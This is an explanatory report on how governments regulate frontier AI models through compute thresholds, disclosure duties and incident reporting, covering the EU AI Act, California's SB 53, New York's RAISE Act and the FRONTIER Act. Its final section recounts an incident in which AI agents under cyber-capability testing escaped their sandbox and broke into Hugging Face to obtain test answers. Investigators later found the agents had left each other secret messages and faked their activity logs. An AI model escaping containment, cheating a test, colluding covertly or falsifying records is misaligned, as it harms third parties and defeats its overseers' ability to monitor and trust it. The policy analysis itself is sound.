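# Government rules on training, sharing and connecting AI models

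## What governments can regulate: training, sharing and connecting AI models

Since 2023, governments have been writing rules for general-purpose AI models, which power chatbots, coding assistants and a growing number of other products. The rules apply when a company trains a model, when it shares the model or access to it, and when someone connects the model to tools, networks or other AI systems.

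An executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023 introduced the first compute threshold, according to the law journal article *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a legal duty begins. President Trump revoked the order on entering office. The European Union adopted its AI Act in June 2024, and by October 2026 California, New York and Illinois had all enacted laws on the most capable models, according to the American Enterprise Institute's report *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Such models are usually called frontier models, meaning general-purpose models at or near the leading edge of capability, though each law defines them differently.

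How much a rule can do depends on who controls the model at the time and whether anyone can reverse their decisions. Both change a good deal over a model's life, so it helps to follow one imagined model from beginning to end.

### The life of a model

The developer, the company that will make the model, first needs chips. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) estimates that producing a frontier system costs hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, and counts five to ten firms in the United States that do it. The developer can buy specialised chips or rent time on them from a cloud company. The difference matters to a regulator because a cloud company can end a rental at any time, while a chip maker has little control over a chip it has already sold. A government that wants to keep chips from someone therefore does best to act before the sale.

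Once the chips are in place, the developer chooses the structure of the network, assembles an enormous body of data and starts the main training run, called pre-training. A language model in pre-training mostly predicts the next piece of text, over and over, while an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, called model weights, to improve the predictions. The developer spends all this money to produce the weights. Anyone who has a copy of them can run and alter the model without the original data and with far fewer chips than training took. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations).

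During a training run, the developer has close to full control. It can stop, go back to a saved checkpoint and start again, and a government could order a halt without cutting off any customers. If the developer rents its chips, the cloud company could also stop the run. However, the weights are already worth stealing, and a government can't recover a stolen copy by giving orders to the developer.

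The next stage is fine-tuning, which is further training that changes how an existing model behaves. The developer might train the model on examples of good answers, reward it for solving problems correctly, or teach it to use tools such as a web browser. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes these steps as using far less compute than pre-training. The gap has been narrowing, though. Ball and Ramakrishnan reported industry estimates in 2025 that training after the main run took 10 to 20 percent of a model's total training compute, and many observers expected the share to rise. A developer that dislikes the result can return to the earlier version. Much of a model's safety training also happens during fine-tuning, such as teaching it to refuse requests for help with weapons. Others who obtain the weights can use fine-tuning to remove that safety training.

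A developer's staff may use a model before it is released to customers, for example to write the company's code or help with research on the next model. During this internal use, only the developer controls the model, and outsiders may not know that it exists. The developer can switch the model off at any time, but the code it has written and the research it has sped up remain. A rule that starts at release does not cover this stage. New York's RAISE Act (the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act) does cover it. The New York State Senate's text of the law defines catastrophic risk to include risk from a model's development, storage and use as well as its deployment.

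The developer must then decide how to share the model, and this decision most affects whether anyone can change course later.

A developer can offer a hosted model, which stays on its provider's servers. Users send requests over the internet, and the servers run the model on each request (a process called inference) and return the answer. The host may be the developer or a cloud company under contract. Either way, the host can filter requests, refuse a customer, quickly replace the model or withdraw it. After a withdrawal, customers keep the answers they received, and a competitor may already have used those answers to train its own model, a practice known as distillation.

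The developer can instead publish the weights for anyone to download, which makes the model an open-weight model. A hospital can then run it without sending patient data to anybody, researchers can examine it directly, and no supplier can cut a user off. But the developer gives up control for good. It can take down its download page and decline to publish the next version, but people in many countries will already have copies that they can run and fine-tune as they please. The developer can also give the weights to a single partner under contract, in which case regaining control depends on the partner deleting every copy.

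The RAISE Act defines "deploying" a frontier model as making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. The definition excludes sharing done mainly to develop or evaluate the model, so a developer can send it to an outside tester without triggering the duties that come with deployment.

The last step is connecting the model to other systems. Suppose a retailer subscribes to the hosted model and gives it access to the company's mailbox, customer database and payment system. Software around the model passes its instructions to those tools and returns the results, so that the model can take the next action. The result is an AI agent, a system that takes actions with little step-by-step direction. It may also interact with other companies' agents. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that the capabilities and risks of such systems come increasingly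 from the surrounding software and the computing power used to run them, as well as from the models inside. A model that is fairly harmless in a chat window can do much more harm if it is able to make payments.

Control at this stage is divided between the retailer and the host. The retailer decides what the agent can access and can revoke its passwords within seconds, while the host can cut off the model. If the retailer had instead downloaded an open-weight model and run it on its own machines, the developer could not shut it off. Stopping an agent does not undo what it has already done. The retailer may be able to recover a payment, but it cannot take back a confidential email once someone has read it.

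### The main kinds of rule

The lightest rules are notification rules, which require a company to tell the government, for example, that it is training a large model or that an accident has happened. Disclosure rules go further and require the developer to publish or hand over information about the model and its risks. Audit rules require someone other than the developer to examine the model or the company's records, which matters because notification and disclosure rely heavily on the developer's own account.

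Licensing forbids an activity until a public authority has approved it. Notification rules can look similar on paper. From January 2027, the RAISE Act will bar large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file. This requirement is much closer to registration than to licensing, because the statement covers matters such as the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the law does not require the state to judge the model safe before the developer goes ahead.

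Export controls require government permission before an item or technology goes abroad or to a foreign national. They can apply to chips and, in principle, to weights, and they work best before the item or technology has left. A shutdown order requires a company to stop a training run or take a model out of service. The EU has a similar power through its AI Office, the European Commission's enforcement body for general-purpose models. If a problem is serious enough, the office can ask a provider to limit a model's availability, stop offering it or recall it, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). The provider of a hosted model can comply fully, but the provider of an open-weight model can only stop distributing the weights, because it cannot recall the copies other people hold. A ban prohibits an activity altogether, with no option to apply for approval.

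### Models, companies and uses

Legislators also have to choose whether a rule applies to models, companies or uses. A rule on models covers any model with a certain property, usually the amount of compute used to train it. A rule on companies covers firms based on characteristics such as their revenue or spending on AI research. A rule on uses covers what people do with AI, whichever model they use.

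The EU regulates many uses of AI. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine prohibited practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, along with "high-risk" uses such as sorting job applications and scoring exams. Regulating uses is appealing because developers can experiment freely while the law deals with harm where it occurs. Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that this approach is as light as it sounds, since compliance costs fall on every business that wants to use AI and can discourage adoption. Rules on models are appealing because they put the burden on a few developers and leave users alone. But the law has to base these rules on a technical property, and the technology may change so that the property no longer tracks the danger.

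Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather regulate large developers as companies, much as American law regulates banks and insurers. They suggest that annual spending on AI research or computing could trigger such regulation. It could cover things that are not properties of any model, such as how a company guards its algorithmic secrets or watches for sabotage by its staff. I doubt it would help much once weights are public, because the people who fine-tune them or connect them to tools may not work for a large developer.

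In practice the laws mix the approaches. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, and the RAISE Act both start from a model's training compute, then put their heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to the law firm Davis Polk (2026). The RAISE Act defines a frontier developer as someone who has trained a frontier model or started to, so the definition excludes the retailer in the example above, which only connected someone else's model to its systems.

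### Where the main regimes stand

The EU's duties for general-purpose AI (GPAI) models have applied to new models since August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It made its first formal requests to model providers on 24 August, according to the lawyer Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply. Wilson Sonsini notes that the EU has postponed its main rules on high-risk uses to December 2027 and August 2028.

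In the United States, SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and a similar Illinois law, SB 315, starts in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The state has already opened registration, and in November 2026 its attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The state laws face some uncertainty because a federal executive order of December 2025 set out directives, including possible lawsuits against states, aimed at the state AI laws it describes as most onerous.

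South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, sets safety duties for models above a compute threshold and rules for uses that can seriously affect people's lives or rights. China's main filing rules for generative AI date from August 2023 and cover services offered to the public, so they do not apply to a model that a company keeps for its own research.

| Regime | Steps it mainly governs | Status in December 2026 |
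|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Release of general-purpose models; particular uses of AI | Model rules in force, with enforcement since August 2026; main high-risk rules start in 2027 and 2028 |
| California's SB 53 | Training, internal use and release of frontier models | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Training, internal use and release of frontier models | Enacted; takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
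| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Models above a compute threshold; high-impact uses | In force since January 2026 |
| China's filing rules | Release of generative AI services to the public | In force since August 2023 |
| US executive action | Chip exports; release of frontier models | Export controls in force; government review of releases began in 2026; the 2023 order on training is no longer in force |

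## How rules decide which models are covered

Most AI models are too small or too specialised to raise concerns about catastrophe. A law on frontier models therefore needs a test that separates a few dozen models from thousands of others, preferably before anyone knows what the models can do. Almost every such law and bill uses training compute as the test, either alone or together with facts about the company.

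### Why legislators chose training compute

Much of the case for this choice comes from Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) and from *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. Both start from scaling laws, which describe how a model's loss (the amount of error in its predictions) falls fairly smoothly as developers train with more compute, data and parameters. Capabilities also improve, but less predictably. For example, early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 could barely do arithmetic, but scores jumped once training compute reached around 2 × 10^22 operations. Compute is therefore a rough guide to what a model can do and an even rougher guide to the harm it might cause, as Heim and Koessler acknowledge.

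The main advantages of a compute threshold are practical. A developer has to reserve chips and money well ahead, so it knows roughly how much compute a training run will take before the run begins, whereas nobody can test a model's capabilities until the model exists. A developer that cuts compute to stay below the threshold will usually end up with a weaker model, which discourages evasion. A cloud company can also confirm how much compute a customer used without seeing the customer's data or code.

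Models that take more compute to train also cost more, so a compute threshold helps to keep small developers outside the rules. Harned, in *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, cites a rough calculation by Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, that a 10^25 FLOP model costs $7 million to $10 million and a 10^26 FLOP model costs $70 million to $100 million. Those are 2024 prices, and the same computation gets cheaper every year.

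### Estimating a model's training compute

For most language models, two numbers are enough for a decent estimate:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens (word fragments the model reads in training). The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Running a token forward through the network takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working backwards to find how each parameter should change takes about four more. Models called mixtures of experts send each token through only part of the network, so for them N is the number of active parameters, those a given token passes through.

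Suppose a developer trains a model with 400 billion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens. Then:

C ≈ 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

This is more than three times the EU's threshold of 10^25 and a little over a third of the usual American threshold of 10^26. The example is realistic, because Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, puts Meta's Llama 3.1-405B at 3.8 × 10^25.

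A developer can also estimate training compute from its hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the running time in seconds, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) also accept this method. Running at half their peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second, 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips would need about twelve weeks to train the example model.

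The Commission wants estimates to be accurate to within 30 percent. Even an error of that size would not move the example model across either threshold. Heim and Koessler make a similar point about frontier models in general. If the compute used in the largest training runs grows about fourfold a year, measurement details matter only briefly.

### Where governments have drawn the lines

The EU has two training-compute thresholds. The lower one, 10^23 FLOP, helps determine whether a model is general-purpose. The Commission normally treats a model above this threshold as general-purpose if it can generate language or turn text into images or video. But the threshold is only indicative. A model that only transcribes speech is not considered general-purpose even if its training took 10^24 FLOP, because it performs one narrow task.

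The second threshold, 10^25 FLOP, triggers the heavier duties. The AI Act presumes that a model above it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Such a model counts as posing systemic risk, and its provider must assess and reduce that risk. The provider must also notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. Because developers plan their compute in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate it before the main training run, so a provider may notify the Commission before the model exists.

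A provider can try to rebut the presumption when it notifies. It bears the burden of proving that its model, despite the compute used to train it, does not match the most advanced models. Its evidence can include benchmark scores or forecasts of them. The provider's duties continue while the Commission considers the arguments. The Commission will not accept safety measures as a reason to exempt a highly capable model from classification. If the Commission accepts the rebuttal, the extra duties end, but the provider must notify again if the facts change substantially.

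The comparison with "the most advanced models" changes as the technology advances. A provider that notified the Commission of our example model today could reasonably argue that it no longer matches the most advanced models, an argument that would have failed in 2023. Conversely, the Commission can designate a model below 10^25 as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

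California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set a higher threshold of 10^26 operations, in addition to their $500 million revenue test. The decree that implements South Korea's AI Basic Act also uses 10^26. The example model would not count as a frontier model under any of these laws.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, keeps the 10^26 threshold and adds two tiers of developer. Representative Jay Obernolte sponsored the bill, H.R. 9925, according to The Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*. A frontier developer is "large" if, over the preceding 36 months, it and its affiliates had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It is "very large" if they had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion. Large developers would have to publish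 and follow a safety framework, and very large ones would also face assessments by independent verification organizations.

The bill is some way from becoming law. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in mid-September that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor.

According to ArcaMax, an earlier draft defined large developers only by revenue, as those with more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. The newer test better handles companies that spend heavily before they have many customers. But a developer must meet both parts of the test, so a laboratory that spent $10 billion on a secret research model and sold nothing would still not count as "large".

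### Fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and modified models

When legislators first discussed these thresholds, they could almost ignore the training that follows the main run. Heim and Koessler put fine-tuning at around 1 percent of pre-training compute in most cases. They recommended leaving it out, arguing that scaling laws describe pre-training and that measuring a model again after every fine-tuning would be impractical. But by 2025 the later stages had grown to an estimated 10 to 20 percent of total training compute, which makes it much harder to argue that they are too small to matter. Heim and Koessler themselves cite research in which techniques applied after pre-training improved models as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would have.

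Legislators have mostly chosen to count later training as well as the original run. The FRONTIER Act adds the computation used in the original run to that used in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) or other substantial modification by the developer. SB 53 counts in much the same way. The developer of our example model could therefore add another 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP of training, nearly twice the original amount, before the model reached 10^26 FLOP.

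In the EU, developers must generally count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. According to the Commission, a developer that uses a model to write 100 practice examples and keeps the best 10 must count the compute for all 100, unless the data is publicly accessible. It need not count the compute for safety testing, failed experiments whose results it discards, or training a separate model that scores answers during reinforcement learning.

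These details answer some of the objections that Ball and Ramakrishnan raised in the same month. They had asked whether compute used for synthetic data and failed experiments should count toward a model's total, and warned that states might answer differently. A model could then be a frontier model in one state but not in another, and developers would have a reason to keep their totals just under the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan also asked about models that keep learning after release. Under the Commission's wording, this learning seems to count, since the total includes any compute that directly updates a model's parameters. If so, a popular model could cross a threshold months after release.

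Coverage is harder to decide when someone other than the original developer does the training. In the EU, a company that modifies another company's model becomes the provider of the modified version if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the company doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, it uses a third of the relevant EU threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk or 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP for other general-purpose models. Its documentation duties cover only the modification. However, if the original model posed systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the new version does too, and the modifier takes on the duties for systemic-risk models.

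One third of our example model's training compute is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which by itself exceeds the EU's systemic-risk line and is enough to train the model on another 5 trillion tokens. Fine-tuning the same model on 10 million tokens of harmful instructions would use 2.4 × 10^19 FLOP, about 500,000 times less. The rule makes sense for a company that substantially rebuilds a model, but it would not cover changes that remove a model's safeguards with little compute. The Commission concedes that few modifications currently meet the criterion and calls it primarily forward-looking. SB 1047, the California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, used a fixed threshold instead, so fine-tuning a covered model with more than 3 × 10^25 operations would have produced a separate covered model.

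### How well the lines have held up

President Biden's executive order set the 10^26 FLOP threshold in October 2023, and the EU's threshold also dates from that year. Developers have since learned to get more from each operation. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research which found that better algorithms had the same effect as doubling training compute about every nine months. If that pace held from October 2023 to December 2026, a developer could now match a 10^26 FLOP model from 2023 with around 5 × 10^24 FLOP, half the EU's threshold and a twentieth of the American one. This is only a rough illustration, since the pace may well have changed, but even a much slower trend would have put the capabilities that worried legislators in 2023 within reach of models trained below the American threshold.

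Some gains in capability no longer come from training. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem at length before it answers and does better on many tasks when it has more time. Ball and Ramakrishnan regard this as a basic problem for training thresholds, because compute that a model uses while answering does not count towards them. They point to o3-mini, a small model released a few months later that matched the full-size o1 in mathematics and coding. Epoch AI thinks o1 probably took more than 10^25 FLOP to train and o3-mini probably took less. If so, the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold separated two models that were about equally good at coding, a skill that matters for cyberattacks.

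A developer can also run many small models in parallel. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask why a system of dozens or hundreds of small models should count as less dangerous than one large model just because each took less compute to train. Harned described an early case in which researchers combined six openly available models into a system that beat GPT-4o, then a leading model, on a test of chat responses.

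Very large training runs seem to have returned after a period when it looked as though runs might stop growing. Earlier GPT models were each about 100 times larger than the one before, and on that trend GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP for pre-training. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* recounts how OpenAI broke with the trend in 2025. But a forum post, *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, estimates that one of 2026's frontier models, probably Anthropic's Mythos 5, took about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, 13 times the American threshold of 10^26. If this one writer's estimate is even roughly right, the threshold still covers the very largest models, and the harder cases are the smaller models that come after them.

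Distillation produces many of those smaller models. Harned warned in 2024 that a company could train a large "teacher" model above 10^25 FLOP, keep it off the European market, and sell a smaller "student" that had learned from it. The Commission has since decided that the teacher's training compute does not count towards the student's total. Suppose our example model writes 1 trillion tokens of private training data for a student with 30 billion parameters. This takes about 8 × 10^23 FLOP, because writing a token needs only the forward pass. Training the student on 15 trillion tokens, including those, takes another 2.7 × 10^24. The student's total is 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, about a third of the EU's threshold, although its teacher is well above it.

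The Commission could still designate the student if it proved capable enough. Merging does not let a developer avoid coverage in the same way, because a developer that combines the weights of several models has to count the compute that went into all of them.

The opposite complaint is that the thresholds cover too many models. Epoch AI has identified 33 models above 10^25 FLOP, in a list that runs only to mid-2025. It estimated more than 10^26 FLOP for only two of them, xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and it called the Claude Opus 4 estimate speculative. It could not rule out that another 22 models were also above 10^25. Many developers publish too little for a direct calculation, so Epoch AI often infers compute from test scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

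| Compute line | Where it applies | Does it cover the example model (3.6 × 10^25 FLOP)? | Models Epoch AI had identified by mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | EU: general-purpose models | Yes | At least 324 |
| 10^25 FLOP | EU: presumption of systemic risk | Yes | 33 |
| 10^26 FLOP | SB 53, the RAISE Act, South Korea and the proposed FRONTIER Act | No | 2 |

The totals are certainly higher now. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 (roughly 10 to 80 across its scenarios) and more than 200 by the start of 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecast 103 to 306 models above the EU's threshold by the end of 2028. The supply of chips gives little reason to expect a slowdown, since the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according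 to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

A regulator supervising 200 models can't give each one much attention. It is also hard to say a model is at the frontier when 200 others have had as much training.

### Who can move the lines

Governments could respond by changing the thresholds, but there are reasons to move them in either direction. Better algorithms make dangerous capabilities possible with less compute, which is a reason to lower a threshold. But as computing gets cheaper, the duties will spread to companies with fewer resources unless the threshold rises. Heim and Koessler add that regulators should also raise a threshold if experience shows that the models just above it are harmless.

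The Commission can adjust the EU's threshold without new legislation. France and Germany have pushed it to raise the threshold and ease the burden on their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that by April 2026 the Commission had still not committed to a change, although observers expected tens of models to exceed the threshold in the following months.

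The FRONTIER Act would let a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security raise the bill's thresholds for compute, revenue and spending, but not lower them. The Under Secretary would have to review the thresholds at least every two years and consider, among other things, advances in the efficiency of algorithms. This instruction is odd because efficiency gains are the main reason to lower a compute threshold. If a dangerous model appeared at 5 × 10^25 FLOP, the Under Secretary could not change the definition to cover it, and Congress would have to amend the law.

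The restriction has a reasonable motive, since smaller developers could be sure that an agency would not bring them under the law by changing a threshold. However, Congress could give them some of that assurance in other ways, such as by setting a minimum below which the agency could not lower the threshold. The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* describes a common arrangement in which Congress writes a general definition and an agency issues a more technical one that it can update.

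### Testing capabilities, spending or the company instead

A law could instead cover models based on what they can do, such as any model that gives real help with building a biological weapon, however little compute its developer used. Heim and Koessler say that capability tests track risk better than compute does. But the tests are hard to carry out, and they come too late to decide who should give notice before training.

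Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that if a law covers developers once they discover a dangerous capability, developers have a reason not to look for one. This seems a serious objection to using capabilities as the only trigger. It applies less to the EU's rules, under which training compute determines when a provider must notify the Commission, and capabilities are considered afterwards.

A compromise is to use "effective compute", which adjusts the number of operations for improvements in algorithms. A model from 2026 would then score higher than a 2023 model that took the same number of operations. This would account for efficiency gains if regulators and developers could agree on how large those gains were. Because companies keep their methods secret, that would be difficult, so a simple count of operations is still easier to put into law.

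Training cost is another possible test. Legislators amended SB 1047 to cover a model only if the compute used to train it also cost at least $100 million, in response to worries that falling prices would bring ever smaller companies under the law. But training cost is not a stable measure of danger either. As training gets cheaper, a developer can make a more capable model for the same $100 million, or an equally capable one for less.

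Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample text for a company-wide spending test covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. They argue that a company changes more slowly than its models, and that a legislator without technical training can follow its spending more easily than its training methods. Their approach would also cover risks that come from several models working together. In one of their examples, a developer has a highly capable agent without dangerous knowledge of biology, and a weaker model with it. Neither might look alarming alone, but the agent could use the weaker model's knowledge.

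The FRONTIER Act borrows part of this idea, but its lower spending test is easier to meet. A company that spent $400 million a year would pass $1 billion within three years, but would never meet Ball and Ramakrishnan's test. Their test would, however, cover the laboratory with no revenue that the bill leaves out. The bill also keeps a compute threshold. To be covered, a developer must have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. The safety framework it must then publish "applies to each frontier model", so a small reasoning model from the same developer could fall outside the framework, even if it was nearly as capable as the developer's larger models.

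Company tests can also miss newcomers that spend relatively little. If efficiency gains continue, a company that spends a few hundred million dollars in total may be able to build what cost billions a few years earlier. It would have a dangerous model but no duties under a spending test, much as a small model can fall below a compute threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that legislators may need to revise the dollar figure as conditions change, though they expect this to happen less often than with a compute threshold.

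Defenders of compute thresholds say much of this criticism misunderstands their purpose. Heim and Koessler describe compute as an initial filter that helps regulators choose which models to examine, but does not settle which safety measures a model needs. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written soon after the SB 1047 veto, proposes two stages on the same principle. Developers would test every model above the threshold for dangerous capabilities, and the government would restrict only the models found to have them. Without a filter, someone would have to run expensive tests on every new model, including thousands that almost certainly pose no danger. Many start-ups, unlike large companies, could not afford this.

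The reply answers the complaint that thresholds catch harmless models well. The developer of a harmless model loses some time and money on testing, and in the EU it may be able to rebut the presumption. The reply is less convincing about dangerous models below the threshold, because a model that never enters the first stage does not reach the second. Transformer suggests counting the compute used for reinforcement learning, and perhaps for answering questions, toward the threshold, or also covering any model that performs as well as those above it. It admits that the last option is "a bit of a fudge". The EU has something similar, because the Commission can designate smaller models. The FRONTIER Act's definition of a frontier model has no equivalent and excludes every model at or below 10^26 operations, whatever the model can do.

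## What covered developers must do: disclosure, incident reports and audits

Most of the duties of a developer above the thresholds involve documenting something and showing it to others. Suppose a developer has trained a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP. Over three years, the developer has earned $8 billion, half of it last year, and spent $12 billion on AI. The EU AI Act and California's SB 53 already cover this developer, New York's RAISE Act will from January, and the proposed FRONTIER Act would put it in the highest tier.

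All four let the developer train and release the model without asking permission. They differ in how much the developer must disclose, who can see the disclosures, and whether anyone checks.

The EU AI Act states its duties in general terms, and a voluntary Code of Practice gives the details. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the Code, while Meta is the best-known company that has not (Christoph 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). Companies can comply with the Act in other ways, but the European Commission has told non-signatories to expect more requests for information and to answer them in more detail.

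### Duties before release

A developer's first duty is usually to identify itself to the government. In the EU, it must notify the government within two weeks of reaching the compute threshold. In New York, it will file a disclosure statement, and the U.S. House of Representatives bill would create a similar federal register for large developers, with a fee. A private company would have to name everyone who holds a stake of 5 percent or more, or who sold one in the past five years. A developer that failed to file would owe $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year, a small sum for a company that has spent at least $1 billion on AI.

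SB 53 has no register of covered developers. *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's study of the law (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), lists which companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape for years how California manages risk.

Covered developers must also have a safety framework, a document that explains how they will find and reduce catastrophic risks. SB 53 counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The FRONTIER Act uses the same figures. In both, the incident must involve certain kinds of conduct, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

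SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, but leaves most of the content to them. The FRONTIER Act would have the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security set minimum requirements within 180 days of enactment and review them every year. A framework would have to explain, among other things, which capabilities the developer treats as dangerous, how it tests for them, how outsiders help with the assessment, and how the results affect its decisions to release a model or use it internally. A developer that significantly changed its framework would have to publish its reasons within 30 days, which would make it harder to drop a commitment quietly. The effect on safety would depend on the regulations, because the bill mostly requires developers to describe what they do, and the Under Secretary could meet its terms by requiring longer descriptions.

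A signatory of the EU Code must have its framework ready within four weeks of notifying the Commission. It sends the framework to the AI Office, but the public may see only a summary. The American laws rely more on publication, so journalists and rival researchers can compare a company's conduct with its promises. The company may still redact trade secrets and security details.

None of these regimes prescribes a particular test or a passing score. The EU requires providers of systemic-risk models to evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and the Code calls for independent outside evaluators in most cases. In the United States the developer mainly chooses its own tests and danger levels, but it can still be accused of failing to follow them. Fortune (2026) reported a complaint by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, about OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's framework calls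 for special safeguards against deception and sabotage when a model poses a high cybersecurity risk. The group claimed that the model had reached that level and that OpenAI had released it without the safeguards, in breach of SB 53. OpenAI disputed this. The complaint was possible only because OpenAI had made a fairly specific commitment, and a company with a vaguer framework would have been harder to accuse.

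The FRONTIER Act would require frontier developers, even those too small to need a framework, to publish a report on a model when they release it. The report would cover the model's intended uses and restrictions, any assessments of catastrophic risk and their results, and how far outsiders took part. The developer could redact parts of the report, but would have to explain why and send the Under Secretary a full copy. If it first released the model confidentially for security reasons, it could send the report to the Under Secretary and publish it later. SB 53 also requires a report at release, and signatories of the EU Code send one to the AI Office. The American reports can be published at the same time as the model, so outsiders may have no time to object before release.

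The developer must also protect its weights from theft. The EU requires cybersecurity protection for systemic-risk models, and the FRONTIER Act would require each framework to cover the security of weights that are not public. Neither the EU law nor the bill itself sets a technical standard. California's SB 53 makes stolen weights a reportable incident only if the theft leads to death or bodily injury, whereas the FRONTIER Act would require a report of any unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights. The difference matters because a thief may keep the weights for months before using them.

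### Incident reports and the Hugging Face breach

SB 53 requires developers to report a critical safety incident to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or to alert the authorities within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger. The report contains little more than the date, the nature of the incident and whether it involved internal use of a model. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), the reports are exempt from public-records requests, but the state can share them with the legislature, the governor and the federal government.

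The RAISE Act cuts the usual deadline to 72 hours. The FRONTIER Act would do the same, counting from when the developer has reason to believe an incident has occurred. The bill would also require a report to law enforcement within 24 hours if an incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury. In the EU, the Code's deadlines for a first report range from 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other serious harms.

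A difficult case for the laws soon arose. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two of its models, one unreleased, could carry out cyberattacks. It had switched off the filters that normally block such requests and confined the models to a sandbox, a computing environment cut off from the internet. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) recounts how AI agents built on the models exploited an unknown software flaw, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models and datasets, to get the answers to the test. Around 700 agents joined the attack, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

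Arnold and Llerena compared these events with the definition of a critical safety incident, which is identical in the California, New York and Illinois laws. Three of its four categories require actual harm to people or, in one case, possibly massive property damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls. The deception must happen outside a test meant to provoke it and must show a materially greater risk of catastrophe. They thought the deception was arguable and the greater risk of catastrophe was the hardest condition to meet, because the breach was still a long way from mass injury.

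California reached a similar conclusion. At a hearing on 10 August, an official from the emergency office told legislators that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. But two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, later investigated and found that agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. These findings make the case for deception much stronger than it looked at the hearing, though they do not settle whether the risk of catastrophe had materially increased.

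A more basic problem with the definition is that a developer must judge whether a model was being deceptive, and what that implies about future catastrophes, before it knows whether it has to report. Those are questions a government might want to investigate after receiving a report. Arnold and Llerena would lower the reporting threshold and let an agency adjust it as the agency learns more. They would also ask for more detail, such as how secure the sandbox was, how long the developer took to notice the behavior, and whether it had seen similar behavior before.

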